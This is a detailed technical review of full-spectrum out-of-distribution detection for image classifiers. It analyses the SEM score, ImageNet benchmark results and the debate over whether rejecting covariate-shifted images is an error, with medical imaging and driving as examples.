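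Even this gain depends on the number of components in the mixtures. With one component for appearance instead of three, SEM reaches 85.81% on near-OOD and 60.17% on far-OOD, slightly less than $\log p(x)$ alone. Across the settings, near-OOD results range from 84.47% to 88.47%, a spread more than three times the gain from the subtraction. Yang and colleagues still consider the method robust to this setting because the near-OOD results differ by only a few points. They compared the settings on the same benchmark they used for the final results.

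The subtraction adds much more on far-OOD, nearly nine points, but this is hard to interpret because $p(x_n)$ alone does better than SEM. The paper doesn't state whether a high or low $p(x_n)$ marked an image as known in this row. If a high value did, subtracting it should have hurt. If a low value did, the known digits must have been less typical under the network's features than most unknown images, and SEM gained by favouring atypical images. That preference would hurt in a test with mostly clean images.

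Fine-tuning raised SEM from 83.03% to 88.47% on near-OOD and from 56.65% to 69.73% on far-OOD. More than half of each gain came from extra epochs with only the classification loss, which doesn't address appearance. Those epochs alone raised SEM to 86.55% and 64.61%. Before fine-tuning, SEM was well below the Mahalanobis score on far-OOD. The paper doesn't report whether the existing scores used a network with the same extra training, so part of SEM's lead may come from a better-trained network.

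### Are content and appearance independent?

The derivation assumes independence, which photographs often violate. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) note in *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a network may recognise ships by the sea or river around them. They use this to explain a small loss of accuracy in their own method, but it is also a problem for SEM.

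Probability theory shows what happens without independence. If $x$ contains both $x_s$ and $x_n$, then

$$\frac{p(x)}{p(x_n)} = p(x_s \mid x_n)$$

SEM then measures how common the content is among images that look like this one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training images show ships, that 90 of these are on water, and that ten images without ships also show water. The share of ships is 10% overall, 90% among the images with water and about 1% among the rest. If content and appearance were independent, every ship would score $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3. Instead, a ship at sea scores −0.1 and a ship in a dry dock −4.5. SEM thus penalises the ship in the unfamiliar setting, although it was supposed to keep such images from being rejected.

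X-rays have the same problem. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* reports that in the BIMCV data, signs of COVID-19 were considerably more common under some imaging protocols than others. The protocol's effect on how an X-ray looks is therefore a clue to the diagnosis.

csID images pose a further difficulty. If nothing in the training data looks like a house number, the data contain no information about which content is typical of that appearance. Both densities are then tiny, and their ratio depends mostly on how quickly the two fitted mixtures fall off far from the training images. The two terms also come from different layers, so if the top of the network has already discarded most of an image's style, $p(x)$ contains little style to cancel, and the subtraction brings style back into the score with the opposite sign.

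### The make-up of the test sets

Altered digits make up 78% of the known images in DIGITS, and SVHN alone makes up 57%, so the pooled AUROC mainly measures whether photographs of house numbers score higher than the unknown images. This favours SEM, which beats the energy score on Textures by 74.45% to 65.02%. But if the same networks produced the standard and full-spectrum results, the energy score would win on Textures whenever altered digits made up less than about 55% of the known images. On notMNIST, SEM would win with almost any mix that included altered digits.

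COVID has the opposite problem, with only 375 csID images. If a detector accepted 90% of the 132 ActMed images, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. All 375 images show infected patients, so a classifier that diagnosed COVID-19 in everyone would label them all correctly. The benchmark therefore does not test how the system handles healthy patients at a new hospital. Yang and colleagues do not state how many BIMCV images they used for testing, so the weight of the csID images in the COVID results is unknown.

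"Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection" announces a comparison of csID images with ordinary ID images, but none of its results tables contains it. The paper also reports no classification accuracy, even though a small network trained only on handwritten digits may well misread most house numbers.

### Later use of the benchmarks and the score

The three benchmarks soon fell out of use. OpenOOD began in April 2022 as the code for full-spectrum detection. But by 2024 it listed the MNIST and BIMCV benchmarks without their csID datasets and offered csID images only for ImageNet and ImageNet-200. Its public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, covers CIFAR and ImageNet. Lu and colleagues chose the ImageNet benchmarks for their 2023 paper because the originals were small and no longer available in the official code.

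The SEM score has had even less use. Zhang and colleagues leave it out of their main comparison on ImageNet, and so do Lu and colleagues. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) uses the name "SEM framework" for the rule that a threshold should accept 95% of clean and csID images together. Its ImageNet experiments cover MSP, max-logit, energy, ViM and the gradient-based score GradNorm, but not the SEM score. How well SEM's subtraction works with a thousand classes and a larger network therefore appears unknown.

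## What detectors respond to on ImageNet

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues ran the full-spectrum test on ImageNet with the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol, and later work used their results as the baseline. When csID images counted as known, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 points, and the far-OOD results showed a similar trend.

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, April 2026) reports full-spectrum results for each OOD dataset. Its near-OOD averages for MSP, GradNorm and SHE match those of Zhang and colleagues, so the table combines results from both papers. The last column estimates the AUROC for csID images alone, using the weighted-average formula with 45,000 clean and 50,000 csID images.

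| Detector | Standard near-OOD AUROC | Full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC | Drop in points | Estimate for csID alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.17% | 60.52% | 17.7 | 44.6% |
| ReAct | 77.38% | 59.93% | 17.5 | 44.2% |
| MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% | 15.2 | 47.1% |
| Energy | 75.89% | 56.61% | 19.3 | 39.2% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 12.6 | 49.9% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 10.3 | 53.5% |
| MOS | 72.85% | 66.17% | 6.7 | 60.2% |
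| ViM | 72.08% | 52.50% | 19.6 | 34.9% |
| KNN | 71.10% | 51.82% | 19.3 | 34.5% |

SHE compares an image's features with the average features of the class the classifier predicts. GradNorm measures how far the predicted probabilities are from uniform, then scores the image by the size of that measure's gradients with respect to the network's weights.

The near-OOD ranking differs between the standard and full-spectrum tests. Among the 19 post-hoc scores with results in both, ASH falls from first to sixth, while GradNorm rises from 13th to first. Only about two points separate the top six in the full-spectrum test, and all the results come from one ResNet-50, so their exact order is uncertain. The large losses of ViM and KNN are less uncertain.

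MOS had the smallest drop that Zhang and colleagues reported. It trains the classifier with the classes sorted into broader groups, so it isn't a post-hoc score. Thirteen of the 19 post-hoc scores beat it in the standard test, but none did in the full-spectrum test. Zhang and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for future work, although they did not test whether the grouping is responsible for its performance. The MOS classifier was also less accurate on clean images, at 72.81% against 76.18% for the ordinary classifier.

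A detector may show only a small drop because it was already close to chance. In Guglielmo and Masana's tables, Gram, which looks at correlations between features, loses 5.4 points and RankFeat loses 5.7, both less than MOS. But Gram starts at only 61.70% and RankFeat at 50.99%.

### Altered known images against new classes

The estimates for csID images depend partly on SSB-hard, where many supposedly unknown images contain known objects. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky avoided this problem by using ImageNet-OOD, their hand-cleaned set of new classes that look much like ImageNet. They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, treating each kind of known image separately. The table shows how well the detectors ranked known images above ImageNet-OOD images, averaged over the 13 networks.

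| Detector | Clean ImageNet | Corrupted (ImageNet-C) | Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Max-logit | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Max-cosine | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| ASH | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
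| ReAct | 63.4% | 41.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% |
| KNN | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

A value below 50% means that the detector ranks the two groups in the wrong order more often than not. Given a random rendition of a known class and a random photograph of a new class, ViM scores the known class higher in only about 36 of 100 cases. Reversing the score would raise this to 64%, but it would also lower the value for clean photographs from 79.8% to 20.2%. Changing the threshold doesn't help much either, because no threshold can accept 60% of the renditions and also refuse 60% of the new-class photographs. That would require at least 36% of pairs to be in the right order, slightly more than ViM achieves.

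Every detector is below 50% on both renditions and sketches, so mislabelled test images cannot be the main reason for the low estimates in the OpenOOD results. MSP, energy and ViM are especially useful to compare because they have nearly the same AUROC on clean images. On renditions, MSP loses about 32 points, energy 41 and ViM 44. The low figures for ReAct and KNN are less informative, since both already did badly on clean images. ReAct's ceiling may have suited some of the 13 networks poorly, because Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky took the settings from the original papers.

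The newer scores also lost their advantage on clean images. When the unknown images came from OpenImage-O, max-logit, ViM and ASH beat MSP by 3.3, 4.3 and 5.5 points respectively. On ImageNet-OOD, max-logit led MSP by only 0.7 points, ViM tied with it, and ASH was 0.3 points behind. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky conclude that the newer scores had benefited from differences in appearance between ImageNet and OpenImage-O. But the two OOD datasets also contain different classes, and ImageNet-OOD has no animals or plants, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of appearance.

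In the full-spectrum test of *OpenEarthSensing* (2025), which uses satellite images, the simple scores MSP and max-logit also did comparatively well in nearly all the image domains. Detectors often flagged known classes as unknown after a covariate shift.

### Matched distances, a zoomed ostrich and untrained networks

Renditions might rank low because they are further from the training data than the new-class photographs. To check this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each, grouping images by their distance to the nearest ImageNet image. They measured the distances with a separate network, trained without labels on a different collection of photographs. They then used a ResNet-50 classifier to compute how well each detector separated each subset from ImageNet.

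Detection improved with distance in both datasets, but at similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected renditions better than new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky fitted a straight line to AUROC against distance for each dataset and compared the lines' intercepts at zero distance. For these three detectors, the 95% confidence intervals of the two intercepts did not overlap.

This is good evidence that distance is not the whole explanation, but it has two weaknesses. First, the statistical comparison is made at a distance of zero, where there are no subsets, so it extrapolates beyond the data, and two lines that differ there could still cross at larger distances. Second, the network used to measure distance was trained with MoCo-v2 to give similar features to recoloured and blurred versions of the same photograph. It may therefore underestimate changes in appearance, in which case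 a rendition and a new-class photograph measured at the same distance would not be equally unusual.

The second experiment needs no distance measure. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky took an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich that the classifier labelled correctly with a confidence of about 100%. MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it above more than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. They then zoomed in on the picture. The label stayed the same and the confidence was still 98%, but the scores changed:

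| Score | Share of ImageNet-OOD ranked below the zoomed ostrich |
|---|---|
| MSP | 95.3% |
| Energy | 83.7% |
| ViM | 61.6% |
| ReAct | 61.4% |

With a threshold that rejects 95% of ImageNet-OOD, a system using MSP would still accept the zoomed ostrich, while systems using the other three scores would reject it. The score can therefore fall a lot even when the predicted class stays the same, though a single picture can't show how often this happens.

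In the third experiment, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky applied seven detectors to five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so they argue that no image should look more familiar to it than another and every AUROC should be about 50%. The AUROC was about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors tended to flag heavily blurred images as unknown, and they ranked noisy images and renditions as more familiar than clean photographs.

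The ImageNet-OOD result is reassuring because it suggests that the dataset resembles ImageNet in its basic image statistics. The other results show that these statistics can influence a score even without training, but they don't explain what happens in trained networks. Renditions score as more familiar than ordinary photographs with an untrained network but less familiar with a trained one, so something the network learns must reverse the effect.

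### Full-spectrum results from 2026

Guglielmo and Masana's own method, ranked activation shift (RAS), changes the features before computing the energy score. It builds a reference profile by sorting each training image's features by size and averaging the values at each rank. It then replaces a new image's largest feature with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second largest value, and so on. RAS has no settings to tune.

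The next table gives selected full-spectrum results from their tests, averaged over all five OOD datasets. As in OpenOOD, FPR95 here is the share of known images that are refused.

| Detector | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet-200 AUROC | ImageNet-200 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 76.25% | 56.54% | 67.18% | 75.07% |
| GradNorm | 75.17% | 69.62% | 63.17% | 85.69% |
| SHE | 74.31% | 67.62% | 64.18% | 81.52% |
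| RAS | 70.25% | 61.57% | 63.61% | 74.47% |
| ViM | 69.06% | 62.63% | 64.40% | 75.03% |
| MSP | 67.71% | 72.23% | 61.41% | 77.93% |
| Energy | 66.67% | 68.82% | 58.96% | 80.29% |

ASH, a method from 2022, has the highest AUROC on both benchmarks. Its lead on ImageNet comes from three of the five datasets, the far-OOD ones, where it averages 86.74%. On SSB-hard it reaches only 54.66%, against 61.33% for GradNorm. A system using ASH would have to reject 84.49% of all known images, clean and altered together, to catch 95% of the unknown images in SSB-hard.

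These results also depend on the kind of network. ASH scales the features by an amount that depends on the ratio

$$r = \frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_{a_j > P_p} a_j}$$

where $a_j$ are the features and $P_p$ is the cut-off below which ASH removes them. If no feature is negative, $r$ is at least one. Many newer networks, including vision transformers, do produce negative features, and then the sum on top can be tiny or even negative. In the standard test with a vision transformer, ASH had an average AUROC of 22.68%, while RAS reached 81.48%. The full-spectrum tables cover only two ResNets, so they provide no evidence that ASH would lead with other networks.

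On ImageNet-200, MSP's near-OOD AUROC falls 29 points, from 83.34% in the standard test to 54.35% in the full-spectrum test, compared with 15 points on the full ImageNet. Much of the larger drop arises because csID images make up more than three quarters of the known images in ImageNet-200. But the formula also implies a wider gap between clean and csID images, about 37 points compared with 29 on the full ImageNet. This could be because renditions are more common among these csID images or because the network is smaller.

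In *AdaSCALE*, Regmi (2025) adjusts this scaling for each image and reports consistent gains in the full-spectrum test. The method slightly changes a small number of pixels and measures how much the largest features move. These features tend to move more for unknown images, so those images receive less scaling and a lower final score. Guglielmo and Masana compare AdaSCALE with RAS in the standard test, where AdaSCALE averages 91.62% and RAS averages 86.55% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. AdaSCALE may therefore do better than ASH in the full-spectrum test too, but their full-spectrum tables do not include it.

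GradNorm still has the best near-OOD result in these tables among post-hoc scores on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, at 62.70%. MOS is higher at 66.17%, and SHE reached 69.66% in 2023 on a classifier trained with augmented images. Most of the recent progress has been on the standard test.

### Mild and strong shifts

Pooled results don't show which csID images cause the drop. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, although they aim to detect covariate shift. They used 14 existing detectors, with features from a vision transformer, to separate clean ImageNet images from altered ones. Because both groups contain known classes, a detector that ignored appearance would have an AUROC of 50%. Higher values are better for detecting covariate shift but worse for full-spectrum detection.

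All 14 detectors scored between 54% and 59% on ImageNet-V2, the newly collected photographs, so they hardly respond to this shift. They scored similarly, between 50% and 61%, on pictures of ImageNet classes made by image generators. They responded much more to stronger changes. On renditions, MSP reached 66.95%, energy 72.53% and ViM 87.06%, and on corrupted images most detectors scored around 75%.

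DisCoPatch, a detector trained with examples of shifted images, separated ImageNet from ImageNet-V2 with an AUROC of 90.60%. The images therefore contain a detectable difference between the two datasets, but ordinary detector scores reflect little of it.

The results table gives identical figures for energy, ASH and a related method called SCALE on both ImageNet-V2 and the renditions, so these are probably not three independent measurements. An ideal full-spectrum detector and a broken one would both score about 50% on corrupted images, so ASH's 50.07% does not by itself show that it works well, and Guglielmo and Masana found that ASH fails on vision transformers.

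If detectors handle ImageNet-V2 well, renditions and corruptions must account for most of the drop in the OpenOOD results. If MSP ranked ImageNet-V2 above near-OOD images as reliably as it ranks clean ImageNet, with an AUROC of 76%, the other two datasets together would need an AUROC of about 40% to bring the csID average down to 47%. Their true AUROC is probably a little higher, because even new photographs tend to lower a classifier's confidence somewhat, which would put ImageNet-V2 below 76%. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports higher AUROCs for ImageNet-V2 than for renditions or corruptions.

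*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests the OpenOOD detectors on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, and treats better detection of these datasets as an improvement. A full-spectrum detector should accept these images, so a detector could lead that comparison because it wrongly rejects them.

### Possible reasons for the sensitivity

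One possible reason is that blurred or redrawn objects produce smaller features, which may shrink all their logits. This would lower the max-logit and energy scores even if the correct class still had the highest logit. MSP would be affected less because it depends only on the differences between logits. This explanation fits the ImageNet-OOD experiment, where MSP ranked above energy.

RAS provides a test of this idea, although Guglielmo and Masana did not design it for this. After the replacement, every image has the same set of feature values, and only their order differs. If feature size were the main cause, RAS should lose much less than the plain energy score when csID images are added. But on ImageNet, RAS's average AUROC over the five OOD datasets falls by 16.3 points, against 17.4 for energy. On ImageNet-200, the losses are 25.9 and 28.6 points. Feature size therefore seems to explain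 only a small part of the energy score's sensitivity, at least in the last layer of these two networks, and which features are large matters more.

They also found that, in the ResNet-50, unknown images produce larger top features on average than known ones but lower negative energy, about 11 to 14 compared with 17 for ImageNet. A large feature raises the logit of a class only if its weight for that class is positive. An altered image may score low because it activates an unusual combination of features, even when none of them is weak.

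The second explanation is distance in feature space. If a drawing of a dog is far from photographs of dogs in that space, scores such as KNN and ViM are directly affected. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's experiment partly supports this explanation. Detection became easier with distance, but distance did not explain the whole difference between renditions and new classes.

Gabetni and colleagues measured how clearly 10,000 clean images separated from 10,000 shifted ones in each block of a vision transformer. For covariate shift, meaning changes in appearance, the separation was clearest in the middle of the network, around blocks 3 to 7. They suggest that the last blocks mainly represent the classes and discard some of the information about appearance. If so, scores computed from the final features would reflect only part of the shift, but the results on ImageNet-R show that much of it remains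 in those features.

They also found that, in most blocks, datasets of new classes were further from ImageNet than the covariate-shifted datasets were. This seems to conflict with the finding that detectors respond more strongly to appearance than to class, but both can be true if the new-class datasets also looked different from ImageNet. ImageNet-OOD was built to keep that difference in appearance small, so its images may not be further from ImageNet than the covariate-shifted ones.

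Detectors may also learn to recognise datasets. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, studied detectors fitted on examples of unknown images. They compared two procedures on 11 ImageNet networks. In the first, they fitted the detector on half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half. In the second, they fitted it on other OOD datasets and tested it on one they had held out.

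A score that needs no fitting had an average AUROC of 89.13%. Fitting a linear detector to the features raised this to 98.91% with the first procedure, but only to 91.65% with the second, so about three quarters of the apparent gain came from learning about the particular dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the fitted detector reached 94.51% on familiar datasets but 74.70% on unfamiliar ones, below the 80.84% reached without fitting.

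Lee and Kang's control experiment suggests that this result may come from a shortcut based on image content rather than appearance. They gave one detector an image's distances to all the known classes in a fixed order, and gave another the same distances sorted by size. Sorting removed the information about which distance belonged to which class, and the second detector's results depended much less on the dataset. With the fixed order, a detector fitted on plant photographs might, for example, classify images near certain ImageNet flowers as unknown. That shortcut would fail on a different dataset, just as one based on camera or style would.

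The OpenOOD protocol tunes detectors on images from OpenImage-O and then tests them partly on the same collection. Lee and Kang found no artificial gain when they tuned a single number on OpenOOD's validation images, so this kind of tuning is unlikely to explain why detectors with only one number to tune score high in the standard evaluation.

The last explanation, spurious features, would account for both kinds of error. These are patterns that help to predict a label without being part of what it means. For example, a network might recognise dogs largely by the fine texture of their fur. A sketch has no fur texture and blur removes it, so the score would fall even though the dog's shape is still clear. A photograph of an unknown animal with similar fur would score high.

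Zhang and colleagues suggested that spurious features explain why training on augmented images often improves detection. They did not test the idea, and the improvement is only indirect support because augmentation changes many things about a network. Researchers could test it directly by removing fine texture from photographs of both known and new classes while leaving the shapes intact. If texture is responsible, the scores of the known classes should fall towards those of the new ones.

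## Is rejecting a covariate-shifted input an error?

In a full-spectrum test, rejecting a blurred picture of a dog counts as an error. This rule is a decision about what a detector is for, and researchers disagree about it. Yang and colleagues defend it on the grounds that the main goal of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data. Zhang and colleagues add two practical reasons, the first being that a person sorting pictures into dogs and cars would not mark an altered picture of a dog as unknown. Second, a flagged image normally gets either no label or a label that users are told to distrust, so unnecessary flags make the classifier less useful on altered images.

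Together, these reasons form an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A covariate-shifted input still belongs to a known class.
2. The system's task is to name that class.
3. An OOD flag withholds or discredits the prediction.
4. Flagging such inputs therefore throws away the classifier's ability to generalise to them.

This argument rests on a difference that Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*: a model cannot correctly label an image from an unseen class, but it can correctly label an altered image of a known class. *COOkeD* (2025), which combines several classifiers into one detector, treats altered inputs as ID because the classifier "should be able to classify them".

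### What the refusals cost

Suppose a system receives 1,000 images, a quarter of which are altered. Its detector rejects 5% of the ordinary images, 60% of the altered ones and 80% of those from unknown classes.

| Group | Received | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 700 | 35 | 665 |
| csID | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| OOD | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 225 | 775 |

A standard test would leave out the csID row, and the detector would look useful because it catches four fifths of the unknown images and refuses few ordinary ones. In use, only 40 of its 225 refusals (18%) are of images from unknown classes, while two thirds are of altered images from known classes. The system answers at most 100 of the 250 altered images, however well the classifier recognises them.

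If the detector refused altered images at the same 5% rate as ordinary ones, it would refuse about 88 images, 46% of them from unknown classes. This percentage also depends on how common altered images are. With 925 ordinary images and only 25 altered ones, the original detector would refuse about 101 images, 40% of them from unknown classes.

### Images that no longer show their class

An image of a dog so noisy that it could equally show a wolf no longer has a recognisable class. Anthony and colleagues raise the same problem for medical images, where a covariate shift can hide or remove the visual cues that a diagnosis depends on. If ink covers most of a skin lesion, the input still has a known class, because the lesion is either malignant or benign and a biopsy could determine which. But the photograph may no longer contain enough information to tell. Anthony and colleagues argue that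 a detector should flag such an image even if the model gives the right diagnosis by luck.

Despite this objection, the argument still holds for images whose class people can recognise, but only for those. A human annotator wouldn't call a ruined photograph of a dog a new kind of object, but might well say they can't tell what it shows. A system that rejects the photograph for that reason is doing what the annotator would do.

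This restriction matters little for the ImageNet benchmark. About 40,000 of its 50,000 csID images are artistic renditions or new photographs, which mostly still show their class. Only about 2,000 have the most severe level of corruption. The benchmark's makers could ask people to label the corrupted images and remove those that nobody can identify. This check is harder in medicine because it needs specialists, who may disagree even about clear images.

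### Inputs outside a model's operating conditions

Even if an image is clear, classifying it may not be part of the system's task. Anthony and colleagues argue that a model is reliable only in a limited range of conditions, and that a detector should flag inputs outside that range. In their tests, the skin-lesion classifier was 20 percentage points less accurate on photographs with purple ink than on ordinary ones, and 9 points less accurate on those with black ink. They add that hospitals often cannot collect training images with every kind of artefact, partly because of privacy rules.

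Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the lesions rather than the ink. Doctors tend to mark lesions they plan to examine further or remove, and these may be harder to classify. The classifier is less reliable on the marked photographs either way, but removing the ink might not restore its accuracy.

Anthony and colleagues cite OpenOOD v1.5 as an example of earlier work that treats covariate shifts as OOD, but this is a misreading.

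The two sides disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Yang and colleagues are concerned with what researchers should try to build, while a hospital has to decide what to do with the model it has. When *COOkeD* says that a classifier "should" be able to handle altered inputs, it states an aim that current classifiers can fall far short of. The ResNet-50 in OpenOOD v1.5, for example, labels only about 35% of the csID images correctly. A hospital can consistently want a future model that can diagnose lesions marked with ink and want its present model to refuse them.

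The harder problem for Anthony and colleagues is deciding which covariate shifts should count as OOD. They acknowledge that these shifts range from harmless changes to ones that make the task impossible, with no agreed boundary, so they decide which artefacts count separately for each benchmark. A 20-point drop in accuracy seems a good reason to refuse an image, but a two-point drop probably is not. If accuracy is the criterion, the detector's real target is wrong predictions, whether or not the image looks unusual.

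Existing detectors are also poor at finding the inputs that Anthony and colleagues want them to flag. In one test, the researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepted 80% of ordinary skin photographs. At that threshold, the Mahalanobis score accepted 63.61% of the photographs with green, purple or black ink. The best of the 30 post-hoc detectors accepted 47.95%, even though the researchers had tuned each detector for the type of artefact being tested. A clinic using that detector would get no diagnosis for a fifth of its ordinary photographs, but would still get one for nearly half of those with ink.

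Training a model to tolerate more variation has a drawback too. When Anthony and colleagues trained the skin classifier with strong random colour changes, its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.5 points. They were trying to make detectors less sensitive to the colour of an artefact, but this did not work reliably.

### One name for two opposite rules

Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, also use the term "full-spectrum", but for a test in which the detector should flag covariate-shifted images. They test models that match medical images with written descriptions, on three kinds of image:

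| Known images | Altered images to flag | New classes to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs, healthy or with diabetic retinopathy | 204 ultra-wide-field retinal images with the same two labels | Macular degeneration, glaucoma |
| Lung tissue, benign or with adenocarcinoma | 300 images of colon tissue with the same two labels | Squamous cell carcinoma |
| Chest X-rays, normal or with pneumonia | 300 CT scans with the same two labels | COVID-19 pneumonia |

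The retinal results show the effect of this choice most clearly. Ju and colleagues first used a standard score that measures how much better an image matches one class description than the others. Its AUROC for separating wide-field images from ordinary ones was 42.4%, which they treat as a failure. When they gave the model more detailed class descriptions, including the typical appearance of the disease, the AUROC rose to 87.7%. On tissue images, the same change lowered the AUROC from 39.8% to 37.5%.

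Yang and colleagues' rule would reverse the verdict on the retinal detector. Its AUROC of 42.4% would be fairly good, because it hardly distinguishes wide-field images from ordinary ones. The improved detector would be worse, because it would reject many images of a known disease. It also separates new diseases from known ones, but less well, with an AUROC of 66.7%, so it responds more strongly to the type of camera than to a new diagnosis.

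The two groups disagree less in practice than their definitions suggest. Both want a system built for chest X-rays to reject CT scans. Yang and colleagues count the scans as a new class, whereas Ju and colleagues count a CT scan of pneumonia as a known class with a different appearance. The colon images are also ambiguous, because they show a known class only if that class is defined as "adenocarcinoma" rather than "adenocarcinoma of the lung".

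The conflict is clearer for X-rays from another hospital. Yang and colleagues want the system to accept them and diagnose them reliably. Ju and colleagues count differences in equipment, image quality and patient population as shifts the system should detect, although they mostly test more drastic changes.

Some of these cases may not need an image-based detector. Anthony and colleagues point out that a hospital can often identify a new device or site from the information stored with an image. A system could use this information to reject a CT scan before it reaches the classifier. The stored information does not show whether there is ink on the skin, so a detector has to find the ink in the image itself.

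### Flags that send a case elsewhere

The premise that a flag withholds the prediction holds only if nothing useful happens afterwards, but Yang and colleagues themselves recommend passing rejected images to people. If a person then labels the blurred dog correctly, the system as a whole has still recognised it. The system could also show the person the classifier's prediction as a suggestion.

Having people review the refused images can recover the lost answers, but it takes time. If each review takes two minutes, the 225 refusals in the example take seven and a half hours, compared with about three hours for the detector that treats altered images like ordinary ones. Reviewers would also find a known class in 185 of the 225 images, and after many such cases they might pay less attention to the 40 that matter. In a moving car, there may be no time for a review.

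Ju and colleagues suggest sending covariate-shifted scans to specialist models instead. A wide-field retinal image could go to a model trained on wide-field images, which might diagnose it better than the original model. To do this, the system has to identify why it flagged the image. In Ju and colleagues' tests, the scores of everyday photographs overlapped considerably with those of both altered scans and new diseases. They warn that such confusion could lead specialist models to start unnecessary diagnostic procedures.

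*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* addresses this problem with DISC, a detector that also reports the type of shift. The paper gives a mathematical reason why a single score may be insufficient. Many different images usually share the same score. If some of the images with a given score become more common and the rest become rarer by the same total amount, the distribution of images changes but the distribution of scores does not. The opposite change also leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. A test that uses only the score therefore cannot distinguish either shifted distribution from the training distribution, or the two shifted distributions from each other.

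The proof shows that such distributions exist, but not that blurred dogs and wolves are an example. The construction would also work if the score were a list of measurements instead of a single number, as long as different images could share the same list. Experiments would be needed to tell whether several measurements are better than one in practice.

DISC uses a diffusion model, a network trained on the ID data to remove noise from images. It adds different amounts of noise to a new image, has the network remove the noise, and compares each noisy version with the cleaned one. The comparisons cover pixel values, structure, texture and other properties, and produce a long list of numbers. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples of each shift, uses this list to identify the type of shift. Without labelled examples, a clustering algorithm can sort the images into a preset number of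 groups.

The table shows how often each method assigned images to the correct type. Each ID dataset had five types, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time if the types were equally common. The first row gives the best result among ten older scores for each column.

| Method | ImageNet, labelled examples | ImageNet, clustering | CIFAR-10, labelled examples | CIFAR-10, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
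| Best single older score | 23.5% | 23.3% | 52.9% | 49.4% |
| Ten older scores combined | 33.7% | 23.4% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| DISC | 62.0% | 47.8% | 71.3% | 51.2% |

On CIFAR-10, DISC did no better than the combined older scores after accounting for variation between runs. Using several measurements helped, but they did not have to come from a diffusion model. DISC had a large lead on ImageNet, but the older scores were unusually weak there. The energy score, for example, averaged 50.59% AUROC on ordinary detection, about the same as guessing, so it could add little information about the type of shift.

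These accuracies do not measure how well DISC distinguishes altered images of known classes from images of new ones, because the paper treats each dataset or kind of alteration as a separate type. For ImageNet, the types are three variants of ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Confusing corrupted ImageNet images with unusual photographs of known classes would lower the accuracy, although a full-spectrum system should accept both. Knowing for certain that an image comes from CIFAR-10 would not be enough to decide whether to accept it, since CIFAR-10 contains dogs and trucks, which are also in ImageNet. One of the types for CIFAR-10 consists of mirror images, and few users would want a system to reject an image of a dog because it was mirrored.

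The version of DISC that uses labelled examples can only identify types of shift its developers anticipated. Clustering avoids this limitation, but it must be given the number of types and was right only about half the time. DISC is also slower than ordinary detectors because it runs the diffusion model at several noise levels for each image.

A detector that distinguished only known from unknown classes would be more useful here, even if it made mistakes. Suppose one examined the 225 refused images from the example and was right 80% of the time. It would release 148 of the 185 known images to the classifier and hold back 37. It would also release eight of the 40 unknown images and hold back 32. People would then review 69 images instead of 225, and 46% of these would show an unknown class, up from 18%. However, the system would answer 18 of the 50 unknown images instead of ten.

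### Uses for which the argument holds

The argument for accepting altered images is strongest when the task is to name what a picture shows, people can still recognise the subject, and mistakes do little harm. For example, a program that sorts a photo collection should label blurred snapshots and drawings of dogs, because users would otherwise have to label them themselves and an occasional wrong label is a minor problem.

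In driving, whether rejecting a covariate-shifted input is an error depends on the conditions the system is meant for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. If the manufacturer sells the car for use at night, recognising pedestrians in the dark is part of the task, and a detector that flags every night-time image makes the system useless after sunset. The manufacturer then has to train and test the model for night driving. If the system is approved only for daylight, it should hand over control at dusk, even though the pedestrians still belong to a known class.

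A change in operating conditions can also cause covariate and semantic shifts at the same time. A car taken to another country may encounter familiar road signs in a different style, along with signs that have no equivalent at home. The argument supports accepting the restyled signs, but a detector that accepts them by ignoring everything unfamiliar will also accept the new ones.

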